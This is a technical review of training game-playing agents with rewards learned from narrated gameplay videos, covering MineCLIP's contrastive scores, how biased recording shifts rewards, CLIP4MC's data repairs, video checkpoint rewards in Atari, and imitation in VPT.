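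Agents can clearly learn something from a reward trained on narrated video. The attention version beat the success signal alone on seven of the eight tasks that allow the comparison, and both scored zero on the eighth. Footage from Minecraft was essential, since agents rewarded by the original CLIP never succeeded at any of these tasks. They failed even against spiders, which agents with the success signal alone often killed. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's creatures look too different from real ones, so CLIP's scores misled the agent.

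The comparison with the hand-written reward is less conclusive. The group ran a paired test on the eight tasks, got a p-value of 0.40, and concluded that the two rewards were comparable. But a test on eight pairs can miss a large difference. The hand-written reward did better by 7.4 percentage points on average, and a 95 percent interval calculated from the same figures runs from 27 points in its favor to 12 points in MineCLIP's. The gap also varied widely by task, with MineCLIP 35 points ahead at hunting cows and 40 points behind at shearing sheep.

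The low success rate at shearing sheep, 12.1 percent, may be due as much to the training algorithm as to the reward learned from the videos. Fan and colleagues also trained one agent for all twelve tasks by having it copy successful episodes from earlier training. This agent sheared sheep in 73.5 percent of episodes, with a spread of only 0.8, though its success at hunting cows fell to 46.8 percent. The earlier training had therefore produced enough successful shearing for another agent to learn from.

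On the animal and monster tasks, the agents received the simulator's true success signal as well as MineCLIP's reward, so *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes MineCLIP as a shaping reward that accompanies the real one. Training alternated between trial and error and copying the agent's own best episodes, and the true signal also affected the copying, because successful episodes always qualified. These results therefore show that MineCLIP can guide an agent toward a success that the simulator confirms, but not that its score could replace that confirmation. Only the creative tasks used MineCLIP's reward alone, and there MineCLIP was also used to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

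None of the twelve tasks was about survival. The agents didn't have to find food, prepare for a journey or decide when to retreat. Narrators seem most likely to pass over these behaviors, so we can't tell from the experiment whether gaps in the narration harm an agent that needs those skills.

### Do over-recorded events earn more?

When a reward learned from videos is a contrastive score, an abundance of diamonds in those videos doesn't mathematically imply a higher reward for diamonds than for bread.

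Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the score that minimizes InfoNCE depends on a ratio, and that the number of mismatched examples doesn't change it. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, state the result for the two-directional loss:

f(v, t) = log [ p(v, t) / (p(v) p(t)) ] + constant

Here p(v, t) is how often the clip and the text occur together, and p(v) and p(t) are how often each occurs. If a clip and a text appear together ten times as often as they would by chance, the score is log 10 plus the constant. A more common clip raises both the numerator and the denominator, so being common does not by itself raise its score.

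*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that InfoNCE learns the ratio only up to a constant factor, so the constant is arbitrary. It cancels when we compare prompts to get P. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows that if training uses only one direction, an extra term can remain that depends on whichever is held fixed, the clip or the text. This term also cancels in P if it depends only on the clip.

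Now suppose that the record is selective. Let p(v, t) describe all play, together with what players say or would say about it, and let s(v, t) be the chance that moment v with words t enters the record. Pairs then occur in the record in proportion to p(v, t) s(v, t). Putting this into the formula shifts the ideal score by

log s(v, t) − log s(v) − log s(t) + constant

where s(v) is the average chance for that clip over all the words that might accompany it, and s(t) is the average chance for those words over all the clips they might accompany. This is a derivation from the known optimum, not a published finding, and it assumes a perfectly trained model with unlimited data.

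If selection depends only on the words, then s(v, t) equals s(t) and the two terms cancel. This leaves −log s(v), which is the same for every prompt and so drops out of P. The reward therefore doesn't change if players talk about diamonds ten times as much as about bread, as long as the mix of scenes that accompanies each topic stays the same.

If selection depends only on the footage, s(v, t) cancels with s(v) instead, which leaves −log s(t). This is a fixed penalty for each prompt, larger for prompts whose words usually accompany over-recorded footage. With two prompts, it can't change which of two clips gets the higher P under a given prompt, but it does change the values of P. An invented example shows the direction of the change.

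Suppose that in 1,000 moments of play, the player eats bread in 900 and digs up a diamond in 100. During each activity, the player talks about it nine times out of ten and about the other activity the rest of the time. That makes 810 meals with talk of bread and 90 with talk of diamonds, plus 90 diamond finds with talk of diamonds and 10 with talk of bread. We can treat the prompts "eat bread" and "dig up a diamond" as equivalent to the two kinds of talk.

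With the ideal score, P compares the share of each kind of talk that accompanies the clip. Without any selection, meals make up 810 of the 820 moments with talk of bread, or 0.988, and 90 of the 180 moments with talk of diamonds, or 0.5. For a meal under the prompt "eat bread", P is therefore 0.988 / (0.988 + 0.5) = 0.66, and the DIRECT reward is 0.16. The table compares this with two records in which selection is equally strong but works differently.

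| What enters the record | Reward for eating | Reward for digging up a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Every moment, equally | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Diamond finds 80 times as often as meals | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Meals with talk of bread 80 times less often than anything else | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When players publish far more diamond finds, the reward for finding a diamond falls from 0.48 to 0.17, and the reward for eating rises. Diamond finds are now common throughout the videos and often appear even while the player talks about bread, so they no longer distinguish talk about diamonds from talk about bread. The effect is smaller if the narration is more accurate. With 1 percent of the talk off topic instead of 10 percent, the same selection lowers P for the diamond from over 0.99 to 0.92.

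Frequency alone is thus largely normalized away, and what remains of it works against the over-recorded event. Imitation has no such correction for frequency.

Real models may not come close to this ideal. In *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Stuart and Wolf (2026) proved that a model with two separate encoders, like CLIP, can in principle approximate any relationship between two kinds of data. But they set aside the effects of limited data and imperfect training, and MineCLIP was trained on noisy pairs with mostly frozen encoders.

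Experiments with photographs give the idea some support. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, found that CLIP was much less affected than ordinary classifiers by how often a category appeared in the training data. They attribute this to each batch containing only some of the categories, so a rare one isn't always compared with all the common ones. When they trained an ordinary classifier on random subsets of categories, its predictions became less biased too. But some bias remained, and it was worse when the training data were extremely unbalanced.

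### How selection can still affect the reward

The last row of the invented table shows a more serious problem, where selection acts on the footage and the words jointly. Players still publish plenty of meals, but they rarely mention the bread while eating it. The ratio of meals to diamond finds is then the same whether players are talking about bread or diamonds, so the model can't use words to tell the two scenes apart, and both rewards disappear.

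A player who says "I'm looking for diamonds" is probably still in an empty tunnel, so a model trained on that narration may give tunnels a high reward when the prompt is about diamonds. Someone who eats every few minutes may mention food only when close to starving, which would tie words about eating to emergencies. Nobody has counted how often either happens in MineCLIP's training pairs.

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) found that CLIP identifies an object less accurately when it is pictured with something that rarely shares a caption with it. Qu and Xie measured how often two words appear in the same caption compared with chance, which removes the effect of how common each word is. They then generated 200,000 pictures, each combining an object with a second thing, and had CLIP identify the object. Its accuracy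 had a correlation of 0.97 with the measure, and was 14 percentage points lower for the most unusual 5 percent of combinations than for the most usual 5 percent. Larger models narrowed the gap only slightly. The study doesn't test the derivation, because it paired two things in one picture rather than a picture with a sentence, but it does suggest that MineCLIP could misjudge a familiar animal in surroundings where players seldom film it.

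Some of what an agent does never appears in any video. The formula has no value for such states, but the network still returns a score. Fan and colleagues ran into this problem early in training, when an agent jerks the camera around and constantly switches direction. Human players don't do this in published footage, and the group report that the quality of the reward "deteriorates significantly" as a result. They added a penalty for abrupt changes in the agent's choice of actions, which made its view look more like the videos. They give no figures for the effect, but this is the clearest case in their work of missing footage making the reward less reliable.

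The derivation also assumes enough examples to estimate every ratio. If only 9 of 640,000 clips show a behavior, the model may learn very little about it, even though the behavior's ideal score is high. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how often concepts appear in several large training sets with how well models handle them, and concluded that frequency determines performance. This is consistent with the formula, which gives the ideal score but not the number of examples needed to learn it. Some kinds of wording are rare everywhere, including the kind used in a prompt like "eat before leaving the base". Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.2 percent of the captions in one large collection actually describe what comes before or after the scene, whereas 3.2 percent contain the word "black".

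The designer's choice of prompts also affects the reward. Suppose an agent stands beside a sheep without touching it, and exp f is 4 for "shear a sheep", 4 for "hunt a sheep", and 1 each for "milk a cow" and "hunt a cow". P for shearing is then 4/10, and the DIRECT reward is 0.15. If the designer replaces "hunt a sheep" with "hunt a pig", for which exp f is 1, P rises to 4/7 and the reward to 0.32. The agent now gets about twice the reward for the same idle behavior, because no other prompt mentions a sheep.

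The goal prompt matters even more. MineCLIP rewards an agent only when the video of its behavior matches the goal prompt better than it matches the alternative prompts. An agent with the prompt "hunt a cow" should get almost no reward for eating, even if the training videos contain many narrated examples of eating. To reward eating directly, someone has to think of writing a prompt for it.

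## Checking and repairing a reward learned from video

After choosing the prompts and the formula, a designer can train an agent and count its successes. If the count is low, the designer knows that something is wrong but not what. A high count can also be misleading if the designer used the reward model to count the successes.

### Watching the agent

Jiang and colleagues trained an agent to hunt chickens, with rewards from the version of MineCLIP that Fan's group had released. Its success rate over four training runs was 0.0 percent. The agent kept looking at the sky, presumably because MineCLIP gave that view a high reward. This could not be inferred from the success rate alone, because an agent that chased chickens clumsily could also score 0.0 percent.

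The agents also received 100 for a kill. Jiang's group calculated the MineCLIP reward with the DIRECT formula, which gives less than 1 per step, and multiplied it by 0.1 before adding it. With γ = 0.99, even looking at the sky forever is therefore worth less than 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, while a kill 200 steps into the episode is worth 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13. Although looking at the sky was worth less than a reasonably quick kill, the agent probably kept doing it because it almost never killed a chicken and couldn't learn what a kill was worth. A large reward for success doesn't make up for a misleading shaping reward if the agent never receives it.

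Similar behavior occurs outside Minecraft. *FOUNDER* describes simulated agents whose reward measured similarity to the goal. One waved its arms near a light switch without turning it on, and another, told to run, stood still. The most useful episodes to watch are failures that received high reward, because they show what the reward encourages besides the task.

### Comparing reward with progress

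According to Jiang and colleagues, MineCLIP gives a similarly high reward whenever the target is in view. An agent twenty steps from a cow earns about as much as one standing next to it, so it has little incentive to approach. This matters most for animals that run away when hit, because the agent has to keep chasing them.

To check for this problem, a designer can plot the reward against a measure of progress. Jiang's group recorded 5,000 steps of cow hunting and estimated how large the cow appeared in each 16-frame window. The correlation between the official MineCLIP reward and the cow's apparent size was 0.62, after a logarithmic adjustment that gave more weight to differences between small sizes. The reward therefore tends to rise as the cow gets closer, but not reliably.

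The group estimated the size with MineCLIP's own image encoder, modified to locate the cow in the picture. If MineCLIP mistakes a brown rock for a cow, both the reward and the measure of progress will be wrong in the same way. The simulator's true distance to the cow would be a better measure.

*VLM-AR3L* reports a harsher test. For each of four Minecraft tasks, the researchers made 100 pairs of images and asked which image came closer to the goal. MineCLIP agreed with their labels 56 percent of the time for milking a cow, 55 for shearing a sheep, 45 for fighting a spider and 39 for hunting a cow, which is about as well as chance. The test may be unfair to MineCLIP, which learned from 16-frame clips rather than still images. The researchers also counted ties as cases where the second image was not better, and a method that only compares two scores will get many of these wrong.

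### Scoring unfamiliar movement

The jerky movement that spoiled the reward early in training is easy to produce, since in the experiments by Fan and colleagues a single action could swing the view by up to 60 degrees. The penalty they added against it is a term in the training loss:

L = ⅓ [KL(πₜ ‖ πₜ₋₂) + KL(πₜ ‖ πₜ₋₁)]

Here πₜ is the agent's set of action probabilities at step t, and KL measures how much two such sets differ. The term is zero if the probabilities stay the same for three steps and grows as they change.

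Smoothing also helps with tasks that require several attacks in a row, which an agent that keeps switching actions will rarely make. So if smoothing raises the success rate, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from a more accurate reward. Jerky movement evidently doesn't ruin the reward on every task. Jiang and colleagues left smoothing out and let the camera turn in steps of 30 degrees, and their agents still milked cows in 84.1 percent of episodes with the official MineCLIP.

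A more direct check needs no training. A designer could take a recording of a successful hunt, add camera jerks, and score both versions. Any drop in the score would be due to the camera movement, because the cow, the sword and the outcome are the same.

### Who decides that the agent succeeded

On the four creative tasks, Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP both to train the agents and to evaluate them. They counted an episode as a success if its average reward was above a threshold. To set the threshold, they had people collect 100 successful and 100 failed episodes per task, grouped the average rewards into two clusters, and took the midpoint between the cluster centers.

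They measured agreement with the human labels by the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of claimed successes that are real, with recall, the share of real successes that the method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The attention version of MineCLIP scored between 97.4 and 100 out of 100 on the four tasks. The group labeled 50 segments of YouTube video for each of five more complicated tasks, where agreement was less consistent.

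| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| Build a house | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |

MineCLIP was probably close to useless for judging houses, despite its F1 score of 63.7 for building a house. If half the test videos show houses, a method that always answers "house" gets an F1 of 66.7, from a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent. The exact baseline is uncertain because Fan and colleagues don't state the size of the negative set they compared with the house videos.

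These five tests also used videos by human players, whereas the judge is meant to score agents. An agent trained on MineCLIP's score searches for anything that raises it, including views that no YouTube player would film. Good agreement on a fixed set of episodes therefore may not carry over to the episodes that training produces. People need to label new episodes from the finished agent, especially those that score highest.

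Jiang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained two agents to dig a hole, one with their own reward and one with MineCLIP's. They had no independent test of success, so they scored both agents with MineCLIP. As they expected, the agent trained on MineCLIP scored higher, since it had trained on that same measure.

F1 weights missed successes and false successes equally, but they affect training differently. If a reward model misses some successes, the agent learns more slowly. If it rewards failures, the agent may learn to repeat them. On simulated movement tasks in *FOUNDER*, the method's own reward had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.47, while a rival reward had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.69. The rival had the higher F1, 0.63 against 0.59. Yet over a wider set of 19 tasks, agents trained with the method's own reward scored 0.81 on a scale where an expert scores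 1, compared with 0.57 for the rival.

### CLIP4MC

Jiang and colleagues repaired both MineCLIP's training pairs and the way it learned from them. They called the resulting model CLIP4MC.

YouTube's automatic transcripts contain many errors and no punctuation, so the group first transcribed the audio again with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, and restored the punctuation with another program. They kept passages of 10 to 35 words that named something in the game. For each passage, they cut a 16-second clip around the midpoint of the speech, divided it into three segments based on changes in the picture, and kept the segment that best matched the words.

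This gave 1.28 million pairs, of which they kept half. They first chose clips in which the thing the player named was visible and large, then filled any remaining places with the clips whose picture and words matched best overall.

The official MineCLIP did the matching and measured the sizes. This cleaning can remove a player's stray remark about bread while in a tunnel, but it may keep a mistake that MineCLIP makes consistently. It also favors clips with an animal or block to measure. A clip of someone waiting for daylight has neither, so it can be included only if places are left over.

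To make the reward rise as the agent approaches, the group changed some of the labels. During training they sometimes exchanged the clip in a true pair for a random clip from the batch. The probability of a swap depended on how small the target was:

P_swap = P_max × max(0, 1 − a/τ)

Here a is the share of the picture that the target fills, P_max is 0.5, and τ is 0.02. A cow that fills 2 percent of the picture or more is never swapped out. At 0.5 percent, the probability of a swap is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. Distant cows are therefore paired with talk of cows less consistently in training, and the model learns to score them lower. The group had first tried giving such pairs less weight, but the model still learned to separate them fully from the mismatched pairs.

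The ideal score from the InfoNCE derivation roughly predicts the size of the effect. If a distant cow and talk of cows occur together r times as often as by chance, swapping half the pairs lowers this ratio to about 0.5r + 0.5. With r = 4 and three rival prompts at the chance level of 1, the DIRECT reward falls from 0.32 to 0.20. With r = 100, it falls only from 0.72 to 0.69. In theory, then, swapping helps mainly where the match is already weak.

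CLIP4MC's reward had a correlation of 0.81 with the cow's size, compared with 0.66 for a model trained on the cleaned data without swapping and 0.62 for the official MineCLIP. The group trained CLIP4MC to follow size, so this confirms that the training worked as intended. Whether the reward is more useful depends on how well agents learn from it. The table gives the agents' success rates in percent over four training runs, with standard errors.

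| Task | Official MineCLIP | Cleaned data, no swapping | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.5 ± 2.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2 ± 1.8 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 74.6 ± 2.1 |
| Fight a spider | 82.7 ± 2.5 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 85.8 ± 0.9 |
| Fight a zombie | 57.4 ± 3.7 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 70.4 ± 8.3 |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 39.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 ± 16.7 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 45.9 ± 7.2 |
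| Hunt a pig | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 30.6 ± 8.4 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 26.1 ± 3.5 |

The repair helped most with animals that flee and made little difference to milking and shearing. With the official MineCLIP, the standard error for cow hunting was almost as large as the mean over four runs, which implies that one run succeeded about 45 percent of the time and the other three hardly at all. Agents trained with CLIP4MC succeeded more often and more consistently. The evidence that cleaning alone helps is weaker, because its gains are about the size of their standard errors.

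Jiang's group trained their own models for 20 rounds and kept the versions that did best on the game tasks, while the official MineCLIP came in a single version. Some of the improvement over it may come from this selection. The baseline for cow hunting is also low partly because of the training algorithm, since the agents in the twelve-task experiment, which also copied their own best episodes, did far better.

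A model that is better at matching clips with words isn't necessarily a better source of reward. The group tested how often a model ranked the right text first among 4,096 candidates. A model trained on clips chosen only by their overall match did so 12.7 percent of the time, and one trained on clips chosen first by target size did so 12.4 percent of the time. After half a million steps of cow hunting, agents succeeded 0.7 percent of the time with the first model's reward and 15.6 percent with the second's. Results on this task varied widely between runs, and the first model did slightly better on shearing. Still, a plausible explanation for the gap in cow hunting is that the matching test doesn't measure whether a near cow scores higher than a distant one.

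Target size does not always measure progress. If the task is to dig a hole, there is nothing to measure until the agent has dug one. Jiang and colleagues therefore capped the swap probability at one half, to preserve what MineCLIP had learned about such tasks. Size is also a bad guide when the agent should back away from a monster. The group assumed that an agent must first approach even the things it should avoid, and a reward built on that assumption gives no credit for retreating in time.

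### Paying only for a new best score

A designer can also leave the model alone and change how its score becomes a reward. Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?*, did this for DECKARD, an agent that learns to collect and craft Minecraft items. A language model guesses which items the agent needs to make others, and the agent corrects these guesses through play. For each item that it has to collect from the world, it learns a separate skill, with MineCLIP as a shaping reward:

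r = 0.005 × max(0, m − 21)

Here m is MineCLIP's raw match score averaged over 50 steps. The agent receives this reward only when m reaches a new maximum for the episode, and it receives 1 for obtaining the item. The first time m reaches 25, the agent receives 0.02, and it receives nothing more if it then stands still and keeps looking at the same thing.

The threshold removes small rewards for vague matches, and averaging limits the effect of a single view that scores high by chance. But the threshold of 21 is arbitrary, because a raw contrastive score has no natural zero. Without other prompts to compare the score with, a threshold that works for trees may be too strict or too lenient for sand.

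The rule also favors slow progress, at least as Nottingham and colleagues state it, because it rewards the height of each new maximum, whereas DELTA rewards the rise. Under Nottingham and colleagues' rule, the agent earns 0.02 if the average goes from 21 to 25 in one jump, but 0.005 + 0.010 + 0.015 + 0.020 = 0.05 if it rises one point at a time. That total is small next to the reward of 1 for the item, but smaller increments would increase it.

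DECKARD's skills started from VPT, the policy trained to imitate human players, and the training penalized large departures from it. The penalty was meant to keep the agent from forgetting what VPT had learned, but it probably also kept the agent's movements close to those in MineCLIP's training videos. The experiments don't show how much the shaping reward contributed, because Nottingham and colleagues used it to train all their agents, both with and without the language model's guidance.

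### Players' choices or loose narration

Most of these failures don't seem to come from players' preference for exciting footage. Jiang's group blame the sky-gazing on speech that doesn't match the picture, and their agents behaved better after the group cleaned the data. But the cleaning changed several things at once, and nobody has published the clips that led MineCLIP to associate chickens with the sky.

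The flat reward near a target has a similar explanation. A player may talk about a cow for half a minute while walking toward it, hitting it and leaving, so the same words accompany every stage of the hunt. More videos of ordinary hunts wouldn't help if players narrated them the same way. Jerky movement is missing from the videos because people don't play like that, not because they edit it out. The remaining failures come from the designer's decisions to reward a steady view or to evaluate the agent with the same reward model used to train it.

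Loose narration still depends partly on what players choose to say, and cleaning can remove bad pairs but can't add comments that players never made. Failures on such short tasks also don't rule out harm from selection on longer ones. Testing for that harm would take an experiment that changes only what enters the record.

### What has replaced MineCLIP

Work from 2025 and 2026 uses MineCLIP mostly as a baseline. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes rewards like MineCLIP's as often noisy and inconsistent, and says they depend heavily on how the designer words the task. The usual replacement is a general vision-language model, which takes images and a question and answers in words.

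*VLM-AR3L* used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from 2024, to compare pairs of images from the agent's own play and choose the one closer to the goal. Gemini chose correctly 76 to 82 percent of the time on the four Minecraft tasks. The researchers then trained two small reward models on its choices, one to score a single image and the other to compare the current view with the view 16 steps earlier. Agents trained on the combined reward succeeded in 52 to 95 percent of test episodes, compared with 9 to 31 percent for agents trained on MineCLIP.

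That comparison probably understates what MineCLIP can do. The MineCLIP agents did worse on all four tasks than agents that received only a success signal, whereas Fan's group found the reverse on the same tasks. The more likely causes are the use of MineCLIP's raw score, which can reward stalling, and the lack of any reward for success. The researchers also left out the copying of successful episodes, but this is a less likely cause because Jiang's group left it out too, and its agents milked cows far more often with the same model. Each figure also comes from only 15 test episodes. Gemini's advantage on image pairs is better evidence that general models judge progress more accurately.

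In *SIMA 2* (2025), Gemini sets tasks for Google DeepMind's game agent and rates a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 according to a rubric. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. This method doesn't require access to the game's internal data or collecting narrated videos for each game.

Other researchers have tried to make errors in the reward less harmful. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses only the step-to-step change in a learned score Φ, in the standard form γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). As with DELTA, which uses almost the same formula without γ, these rewards largely cancel out, so a wrong score can slow learning but shouldn't change which behavior is best. In *FOUNDER*, the reward depends on the predicted number of steps to the goal, which encourages the agent to approach it. FOUNDER matched or beat a method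 based on MineCLIP on three of five Minecraft tasks and did worse on the other two.

General models have trouble with rare events. In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) used the model Qwen-3.5 to estimate, from recordings of people playing the racing game Trackmania, whether the car was moving forward, staying in the middle of the road or hitting a barrier. They trained an agent on these estimates and compared the agent's predictions of the three rewards with data from the game. The F1 score was 96 for forward movement and 26 or 13 for barrier hits, depending on the requested driving style. Accuracy for barrier hits was much higher, at 86 or 91 percent, but the car touched a barrier only 11 or 9 percent of the time, so never predicting a hit would have been at least as accurate.

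Schmid and Frosio suspect that the recordings partly caused the problem, because the human drivers may have used one style more than the other, but they didn't test this. They also point out that a hit may last only a few frames, while Qwen gave one estimate for every six frames, and that the agent saw the game at low resolution.

If a game keeps a useful score, a designer may not need a learned reward. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes an agent trained on score changes in browser games. Of 2,522 games, only 395 were self-contained and had a score that changed often enough, which suggests that this approach leaves out many games.

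Agents can also imitate gameplay videos directly. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of MineDojo's creators, trained an agent this way on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. How often a behavior appears in the videos directly influences what an agent learns by imitation, an effect that a contrastive score largely removes. Improving agents without any material from players remains difficult. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested methods that use no demonstrations or outside knowledge of the game, and none of them consistently raised performance across all its games.

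The move to general models makes the gameplay record harder to audit. Anyone can look up the videos in MineDojo, but Google doesn't publish a list of the videos and wiki pages that Gemini learned from. However, a designer can ask a general model about behavior that narrators ignore, for example by adding a line to the rubric about whether the player packed enough food. The model may answer incorrectly, but the designer can check its answer against the game's count of the food in the player's pack.

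## Rewarding an agent for retracing recorded play

MineCLIP's reward depends only on the agent's last 16 frames. A designer can instead reward the agent for passing through the same scenes as one recorded playthrough, in the same order. This favors a customary path more directly than any other use of a gameplay record, because it rewards the agent for repeating whatever the player did, necessary or not.

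### Checkpoints along a video

*Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018) tested this on three Atari games that earlier agents played badly: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye. In Montezuma's Revenge, the first points come after about 100 steps of climbing and jumping. With 18 possible actions at each step, there are 18¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so an agent that acts at random will almost never score.

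YouTube footage differs from what the agent sees in size and color, and streamers put text over it, so comparing pixels doesn't work. The group therefore trained an encoder to give the same moment in two videos similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The encoder learned by solving two guessing tasks, using three unlabeled videos per game.

In the first task, it sees two frames from the same video and guesses whether they are 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–20 or 21–200 frames apart. The loss is

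L_time = −(y₁ log ŷ₁ + y₂ log ŷ₂ + … + y₆ log ŷ₆)

where ŷₖ is the probability the network gives to interval k, and yₖ is 1 for the true interval and 0 for the others. A channel logo looks the same throughout a video and doesn't help with this task, but the player's position does. In the second task, the network sees a frame, hears a few milliseconds of sound, and guesses how far apart they are. Atari games make distinctive sounds when the player jumps or picks something up, so this task draws the network's attention to those events. The total loss is L_time + λL_sound, where λ sets the weight of the second task.

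To test the encoder, the group took a frame from one video, found the most similar frame in a second video, and then searched the first video for the frame most similar to that match. With the encoder, the search ended within one frame of where it started 44.2 percent of the time, compared with 30.5 percent for raw pixels.

They then took a single video of each game and placed a checkpoint every 16 frames, or about once a second. The reward is

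r = 0.5 if the agent's view matches an eligible checkpoint with similarity above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Similarity can be at most 1. The agent can earn reward only from the next two checkpoints after the last one it collected. A ten-minute video has about 560 checkpoints, worth a total reward of 280.

The table shows the average score of the best agent for each game. DQfD, an earlier method, had access to the human demonstrators' exact actions and rewards.

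| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint reward only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoint reward and game score | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |
| DQfD | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Average human | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |

Agents trained with the same algorithm on the game score alone never earned a point in Montezuma's Revenge or Pitfall. The agents in the first row never received the game score during training, so the score is an independent measure of their success.

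Adding the game score to the reward raised the agent's result by 56 percent in Montezuma's Revenge and 40 percent in Pitfall, but by less than 1 percent in Private Eye. The scores that Aytar and colleagues list for their videos may explain the difference. The four Private Eye videos have scores within 300 points of each other, at about 101,700, so those players had probably collected nearly everything the game offers, and an agent retracing their path would gain little by leaving it. The video scores for the other two games vary widely, from 6,100 to 242,900 in Montezuma's Revenge. In those games, the agent could have earned the extra points by leaving the path or by following it more reliably, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

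Every listed video also shows a score above the human average for its game. Selecting the videos helped, because a random sample of recorded games would have included many poor routes.

### Shortcuts, detours and pace

Suppose the player in the video leaves a room by climbing down one ladder, crossing the floor and climbing up another to a door, passing checkpoints 4 to 10 on the way. The agent has collected checkpoint 3 and jumps straight to the door, which is checkpoint 10. Only checkpoints 4 and 5 are eligible, and that doesn't change when it jumps, so the agent earns nothing at the door or in any later room. If the video has 500 checkpoints, the agent misses out on 497 × 0.5 = 248.5 in reward unless it goes back and takes the ladders.

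A detour reduces the agent's return much less, because the next checkpoints stay eligible while the agent is away. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 50-step detour multiplies the present value of all later rewards by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If the detour raises the agent's chance of surviving the next stretch from 50 to 90 percent, it is still slightly worthwhile, since 0.9 × 0.61 is about 0.55, compared with 0.5 without the detour. An agent can therefore learn to do useful things that the player never did, as long as they lead to more checkpoints soon enough.

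The reward also depends on the player's pace. If the player spends 32 seconds in one room and 16 in another, the first produces 30 checkpoints, for a total reward of 15, and the second produces 15, for a total of 7.5, even if the second room matters more. If the player stood still to think, the checkpoints from that pause look alike, and the agent can collect them one after another by standing in the same place. A cut in the video leaves a gap with no checkpoints, and the agent has to find its own way across, with only the next checkpoint to reward it.

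The choice of video matters too. Aytar and colleagues trained agents on three different videos of Montezuma's Revenge. All three agents cleared the first level, but one scored higher than the others.

Retracing a path on screen works in these games because their layouts stay the same. Minecraft and NetHack generate a new world for each game, so a checkpoint from someone else's video may show a place that doesn't exist in the agent's world. The way players act in a given kind of situation does carry over.

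### Learning players' habits

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a Minecraft agent to imitate players and then used reinforcement learning to improve it. They found videos by searching for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and excluded those whose titles or descriptions contained words like "timelapse" or "multiplayer". This left about 270,000 hours of video.

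Paid workers then labeled 8,800 frames, and a classifier trained on these labels selected about 70,000 hours of survival-mode footage without logos or webcam pictures. The workers recognized survival mode by the health and hunger bars at the bottom of the screen, which are missing in creative mode. The filter therefore probably removed many videos of showpiece buildings, counteracting players' preference for publishing feats.

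The model that inferred the players' keypresses from the surrounding frames learned from 1,962 hours of contractors' play and identified 90.6 percent of keypresses correctly. In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) warn that an overall figure like this can hide failures on rare actions. If the model often misses a key, the agent will see too few examples of that key being used, even when the footage contains many.

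The agent then learned to predict the players' actions, by minimizing

L = −[log π(a₁ | o₁) + log π(a₂ | o₁, o₂) + …]

where a₁ and o₁ are the first action and the first frame, and π is the probability the agent gives to the action. With unlimited data, the best solution is to choose each action as often as players in the record choose it in the same situation.

Imitation lacks the ratio that largely cancels the effect of frequency in a contrastive score. If s(o, a) is the chance that a moment with situation o and action a enters the record, the ideal agent chooses a with probability

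π(a | o) s(o, a) / [π(a | o) s(o, a) + π(b | o) s(o, b) + …]

where π now stands for what players really do, and b and so on are the other possible actions. If selection depends only on the situation, s cancels. It therefore doesn't matter, in theory, that hungry moments are rare in the videos. What matters is what the videos show players doing when they are hungry.

Suppose players with a low hunger bar eat 90 percent of the time and continue digging 10 percent of the time. If editors are 80 times as likely to keep footage of digging as footage of eating, the share of eating in the record is (0.9/80) / (0.9/80 + 0.1), or about 10 percent. An agent that imitates this record perfectly will usually dig when its hunger bar is low.

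Imitation can exaggerate how often players do something. Players in Baker and colleagues' data pressed nothing 35 percent of the time, but early versions of the agent were often idle more than 95 percent of the time. A player who has been idle for a second is likely to stay idle for another, and an agent that copies this probably gets stuck. The group deleted the idle frames, but later found that it was better to delete only runs of three or more.

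The resulting agent chopped trees, swam, hunted animals, and ate berries and mushrooms, so eating was common enough in the videos for the agent to learn it. But the agent made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44.

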